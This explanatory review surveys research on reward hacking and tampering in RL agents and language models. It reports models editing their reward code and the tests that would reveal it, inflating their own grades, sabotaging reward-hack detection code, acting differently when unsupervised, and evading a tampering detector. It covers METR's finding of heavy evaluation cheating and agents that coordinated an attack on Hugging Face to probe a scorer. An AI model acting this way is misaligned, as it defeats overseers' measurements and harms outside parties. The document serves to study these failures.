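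Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave these environments to language models as text. Without training on the tomato task, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. But the prompts explained neither the goal nor the reward, so a gap like this may reflect confusion. Confusion can also look like good behaviour. In an environment with an off-switch, a Qwen model got a high hidden score because it mistook the tile that shuts it down for an item to collect.

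Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. In the boat race, the two largest reached about 22 on the visible reward and about 0 on the hidden score, where completing laps would have earned about 50. Both models found the back-and-forth trick immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had no laps to reinforce. In another environment, prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it.

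That other environment has a shortcut. Taking it lowers the visible reward by 30 points only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the games, but it always lowers the hidden score by 30. An agent that always takes the shortcut therefore has a hidden score 15 points below its visible reward on average. Two of the three runs with 7 billion parameters fit this pattern, with about 25 visible and 10 hidden. The model with 14 billion parameters had the same gap, but at about 40 and 25. Since 40 is roughly the maximum, it can't have incurred the visible penalty often, so it must usually have avoided the shortcut when the supervisor was present and taken it when the supervisor was absent.

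The larger model's behaviour isn't reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if the untrained model is the base policy. The untrained model scored close to the minimum, so training raised even the hidden score. A definition based on average true reward can therefore exclude an agent that has learned to behave differently when it isn't observed.

### Asking about one action while taking another

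*REALab* (2020) makes tampering possible through the physics of a simulated 3D world, whereas the designers of a gridworld decide exactly how an agent can cheat. The distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by moving the blocks. In the main task, the agent should collect small apples worth 1 point, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10.

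Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a way to remove the incentive to tamper. A supervisor rates how good an action would be in the present situation, including its long-term effects, so the agent only needs to choose the highest-rated action and doesn't have to plan ahead. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

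Suppose the robot arm can either grip the box, which deserves a rating of 1, or push the scoring equipment, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. If the robot learns from ratings of the action it takes, pushing gets 10 and gripping gets 1, so it learns to push. Now suppose it asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes, and it pushes half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. Gripping averages 6 and pushing averages 5, so the robot learns to grip.

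This works even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering, but the tampering must add the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. If the robot could change only the ratings for pushing, it would again learn to push. If it could replace every rating with the same number, it would learn nothing.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
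| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often tampering happens by accident, because an agent whose reward can't be tampered with gains nothing by moving the blocks. The best decoupled agent tampered no more often than this baseline. However, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval at all. Agents that learned from ratings of their own actions still tampered when they came across the blocks, but they didn't seek them out.

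The approval signal was also unusually good because it came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. The experiment therefore assumes a supervisor who knows how to do the task. Each result averages only two training runs.

The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and the agent received a penalty whenever the detector flagged any. The detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned a different way to move the blocks and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

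The learning algorithm also affected tampering. When Uesato and colleagues removed a correction for how often the Q-learning agent asked about each action, tampering rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. Analysing the objective alone, for instance with a causal influence diagram, might not reveal this difference.

According to *REALab*, tampering is less likely in its environment than in the real world, because its feedback blocks are less involved in the task than people are in many real tasks. An assistant that learns from its user's ratings, for example, constantly interacts with the user. REALab is therefore an easy test, and an agent that passes it may still tamper elsewhere.

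### Models that grade themselves

A language model can influence its reward without moving anything if its training uses its own evaluations. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested an extreme case with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether a film review was positive, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under three conditions:

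- **Control.** The model answers, and an external measure of accuracy is its reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer from 0 to 1, but the reward is still the external measure.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's own grade is its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting prove that if an action with the maximum reward is always available and honest work earns less on average, the best policy always chooses that action. In this experiment, that action is for Llama to give itself a grade of 1.

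The honest condition is the more informative comparison because it uses the same grading prompt. In summarisation, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where they didn't. Control over the reward accounts for the difference of about 0.37. Some of the remaining 0.55 may come from the external measure, ROUGE, rather than overconfidence, because ROUGE counts how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference, and a good summary in different words can score low.

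In the selfgrade condition, the reward contained no information about the summary, but training updated the model's summary-writing along with its grading. A high grade therefore reinforced whatever summary came before it, so the low accuracy doesn't mean that the model wrote bad summaries on purpose. Mistral still answered 75% of arithmetic problems correctly while inflating its grades, which shows that a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

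Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks favour inflation early in training, because the reward for honest work is less certain. They don't say how many times they repeated the training, so differences between tasks may partly reflect chance. Whether inflation counts as tampering depends on the definition, because the researchers used the model's own answer as the measure, so the model didn't interfere with a measuring process.

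Taking the grade out of the reward removed the direct incentive to inflate it. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

### Tampering that training never rewarded

In all these experiments, training rewarded the tampering itself. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model that learns milder kinds of gaming will tamper with its reward without being rewarded for it. They trained models on a series of tasks that began with flattering a user's political views and progressed to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The final task, which was not used for training, let the models edit the code that calculated their reward.

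The models edited their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In 7 of those trials they also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials, which makes a true rate above about 0.003% unlikely, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training the models not to flatter users or alter checklists reduced reward editing but did not eliminate it.

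*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, used coding tasks from the company's actual training. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on such tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning reward. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of trials.

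Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on what the model learns cheating means, as well as on the reward. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

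Both studies made it easier for the model to discover how to cheat, either by giving it access to the reward code or by describing the methods beforehand. They are therefore better evidence of what a model does after it learns to cheat than of how often ordinary training would teach it to.

### Trial and error or planning

Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would work out how its reward arises and then plan to control it. The tampering experiments provide little evidence for or against this. A2C, Rainbow and the agents in REALab have no explicit world model. They tamper because they happen to take an action that earns more reward, and training reinforces it. The language models may predict the results of their actions internally, but none of these studies tests whether such predictions led them to tamper.

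An agent can learn to tamper by trial and error only when the tampering is easy to find. An agent could reach the bucket in a few steps, and a model that grades itself produces a grade in every round. If tampering took ten exact moves, with four possible moves at each step, an agent acting at random would succeed in about one in a million attempts. A planner with an accurate world model could find the same sequence without ever carrying it out.

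To test whether planning leads to tampering, an experimenter could let the robot arm learn how its camera bracket turns while the scoring program is switched off. The robot would also learn to predict scores from ordinary pictures. One version would plan with its world model, and another would learn from the same records without a world model. Neither would have received a reward for turning the camera. If only the planner turned the camera towards the poster on its first attempt, planning would be the likely cause. The experimenter could then shorten the planner's horizon to fewer steps than the turn requires, which should stop the behaviour.

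## Observations of frontier systems

An experimenter who builds a robot arm knows whether it has a world model. This is harder to tell for a language-model agent, which writes commands and reads the results, because its developer usually trains a single network to do everything. It is harder still because the term "world model" is used loosely, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also remarks. For a language agent, the important questions are whether it has learned what its actions lead to and whether it uses that knowledge to choose between them.

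### A world model inside a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They did so by showing how to work out the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

To find out how often a robot's grip slips, someone can give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a left button and then grip a box 100 times with at most k slips, or press a right button and then grip it 100 times with more than k slips. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome, so it presses right when k is 0 and left when k is 50. If it switches to the left button at k = 10, this shows that the grip slips about 10% of the time, without the robot having to state a probability.

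Let p be the true probability of an outcome, n the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ its largest shortfall compared with the best possible policy. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent achieves at least 72% success wherever the best policy achieves 80%. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.1, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.045. For an event with a probability of only 0.001, it is about 0.005, almost five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard and still know very little about rare events.

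The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible damage such as a crushed box. The policy must also be deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, though for random policies the shortfall δ must be below one half. Agents that care only about the next state are an exception, since Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

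The method was also tested on agents in a small random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main condition, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

The theorem doesn't protect an agent from model exploitation. A robot whose world model included the jumping box would fail at some goals that involve sideways swipes, so it wouldn't meet the theorem's condition. The theorem also doesn't show that any particular language agent meets that condition. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

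### Agents that decline to simulate

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language agents benefit from a good simulator, as one would expect if they routinely chose actions by comparing predicted outcomes. It used nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families that read both text and images. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in and pushing boxes onto targets. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an accurate copy of the environment, so errors in the simulator can't explain poor results.

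Most of the models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had the simulator. GPT-5 succeeded in only 47% of tasks without it, so even the stronger models had room to improve. Across all the experiments, including those with questions about pictures, some agents used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents misused the predictions about 15% of the time, for example by considering only one possible future or overriding the simulation with their own confident reasoning. Within the GPT family, larger models called the simulator less often.

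An agent that chooses not to use a simulator may still predict outcomes internally, and Qian and colleagues suggest that the larger models relied on their own reasoning. The models they tested are also older than the ones in the incidents below. But the results are evidence against the idea that language agents plan by running many rollouts and picking the best. These agents probably have a good deal of predictive knowledge and use it unevenly.

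### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

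METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of this in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
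| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

To see why the numbers differ so much, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It cheats in six and honestly completes two of the other four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 50% if the six attempts are discarded. None of these measures how often the model would succeed if it couldn't cheat, because nobody knows how the six attempts would have gone. Discarding the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful for METR's estimate of the horizon.

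METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The finding shows that a capable model's score can differ from the work it is supposed to measure, in this case by a factor of more than 20. It is weaker evidence of how often the model would cheat elsewhere, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

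### Problems with no honest solution

Developers sometimes measure cheating with coding problems that have no legitimate solution, so any apparent success must be a hack. *Reward Hacking* summarises such results from the system card, or published safety report, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's hack rates in the two conditions were 37.5% and 20.0%, the lowest of all the models compared. In two cases in a separate assessment, the model changed a scoring system so that it always gave perfect scores.

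The hack rates would be misleading as estimates for everyday work, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task. If 5% of a user's tasks were impossible and the model hacked 37.5% of those and no others, it would hack about 2% of all tasks. But impossible tasks also occur by accident, and they played a large part in the most serious case so far.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal answers.

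The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were, by mistake, impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass and soon worked out how to produce the answers that the scorer expected. They could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained answer. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, but the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to learn about it and deceive it.

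The agents' model of the scorer was therefore wrong. The error made a successful cheat look useless, and the agents went on to do something much worse. The robot's error in the jumping box example has the opposite effect, making a useless action look successful.

METR used AI agents to classify the motives that 100 of the attackers expressed in their written reasoning as they joined. Of these attackers, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive was an interest in the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and says that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

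The figures also can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the shared message board, and all 100 agents in the sample had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

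Unclear instructions do not explain this incident well, because the agents were clearly told to use only the intended method, and many of them acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, reports similar behaviour, with models sometimes ignoring instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning. Ambiguity may explain more of the cheating in METR's coding tasks, where the wording varied from task to task.

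### Seeking the score or finishing the task

Some commentators see such events as reward-seeking, where a model has learned to value a high score and works out how to get one. The incident is some evidence for this view. The agents had the right answers but kept going because they thought those answers wouldn't pass. They tried to find out what the scorer would check, and many wanted to alter the record of their actions. This looks like what Cohen and colleagues predict, that an agent will learn how its reward arises and then try to control it.

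Others think the agent has learned to pursue task completion too persistently. Training rewards completed work, so it may strengthen persistence and a habit of getting round obstacles without creating any goal about reward, as one would expect from Turner's objection. On this view, an agent given an impossible task treats the scorer as another obstacle to get round. Such habits can also spread beyond the situations that produced them. Denison and colleagues and the November 2025 Anthropic study both found that models that had learned to cheat went on to do things that training had never rewarded.

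Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information about the scorer for other agents, which is hard to explain if each agent wanted only its own high score. Several believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. But they had nothing to gain unless they cared how the other agents did. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had some training in collaboration, which could explain why they followed each other's requests.

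The agents worked hard to alter the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned that the same record might include their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that the agents had learned in training that scorers don't react to this reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, at least part of their behaviour was a habit from training rather than a plan based on what this particular scorer might see.

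In a benchmark, completing the task and passing the scorer are nearly the same thing, and an agent can plan carefully for either. The same transcripts can therefore fit an agent that aims to complete the task or one that aims to pass the scorer.

### Evidence that would distinguish the explanations

An experimenter could test whether an agent is aiming at the score or the result by giving it a task where the two conflict. For example, the scorer could wrongly fail a faulty program if the agent repairs it, and give full marks if the agent leaves it broken. The agent knows this in advance, and its instructions ask only for a working program. An agent that seeks the score should leave the program broken, while one that wants to finish the task should repair it. The experimenter would need to repeat this with many kinds of task, because an agent that suspects a test may believe that a hidden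 scorer is checking whether it behaves well. This is a difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR found often reasoned about the evaluation it was in.

A different comparison would show whether the agent plans or repeats a habit. Two groups of agents could receive the same task but read different documents about an unfamiliar scoring system. The first group would read that the scorer checks only the final answer, and the second that it also checks the record of the work. If only the second group tries to alter the record, and does so on its first attempt, its beliefs about the scorer are guiding its actions. If both groups try, a habit is more likely. The Hugging Face agents resembled the second group because they acted on a check they had only read about, but there was no equivalent of the first group to compare them with.

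Unclear instructions are the easiest explanation to test. The experimenter can state the rule in some runs and leave it out in others, and ask separate copies of the model whether the action is allowed. If the copies correctly answer that it isn't, and the model takes the action anyway, the model has not misunderstood the instructions.

None of these tests would show where the behaviour came from. To find out, investigators would need the training records and copies of the model saved at different points in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly and whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Its own work at OpenAI took six days and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.
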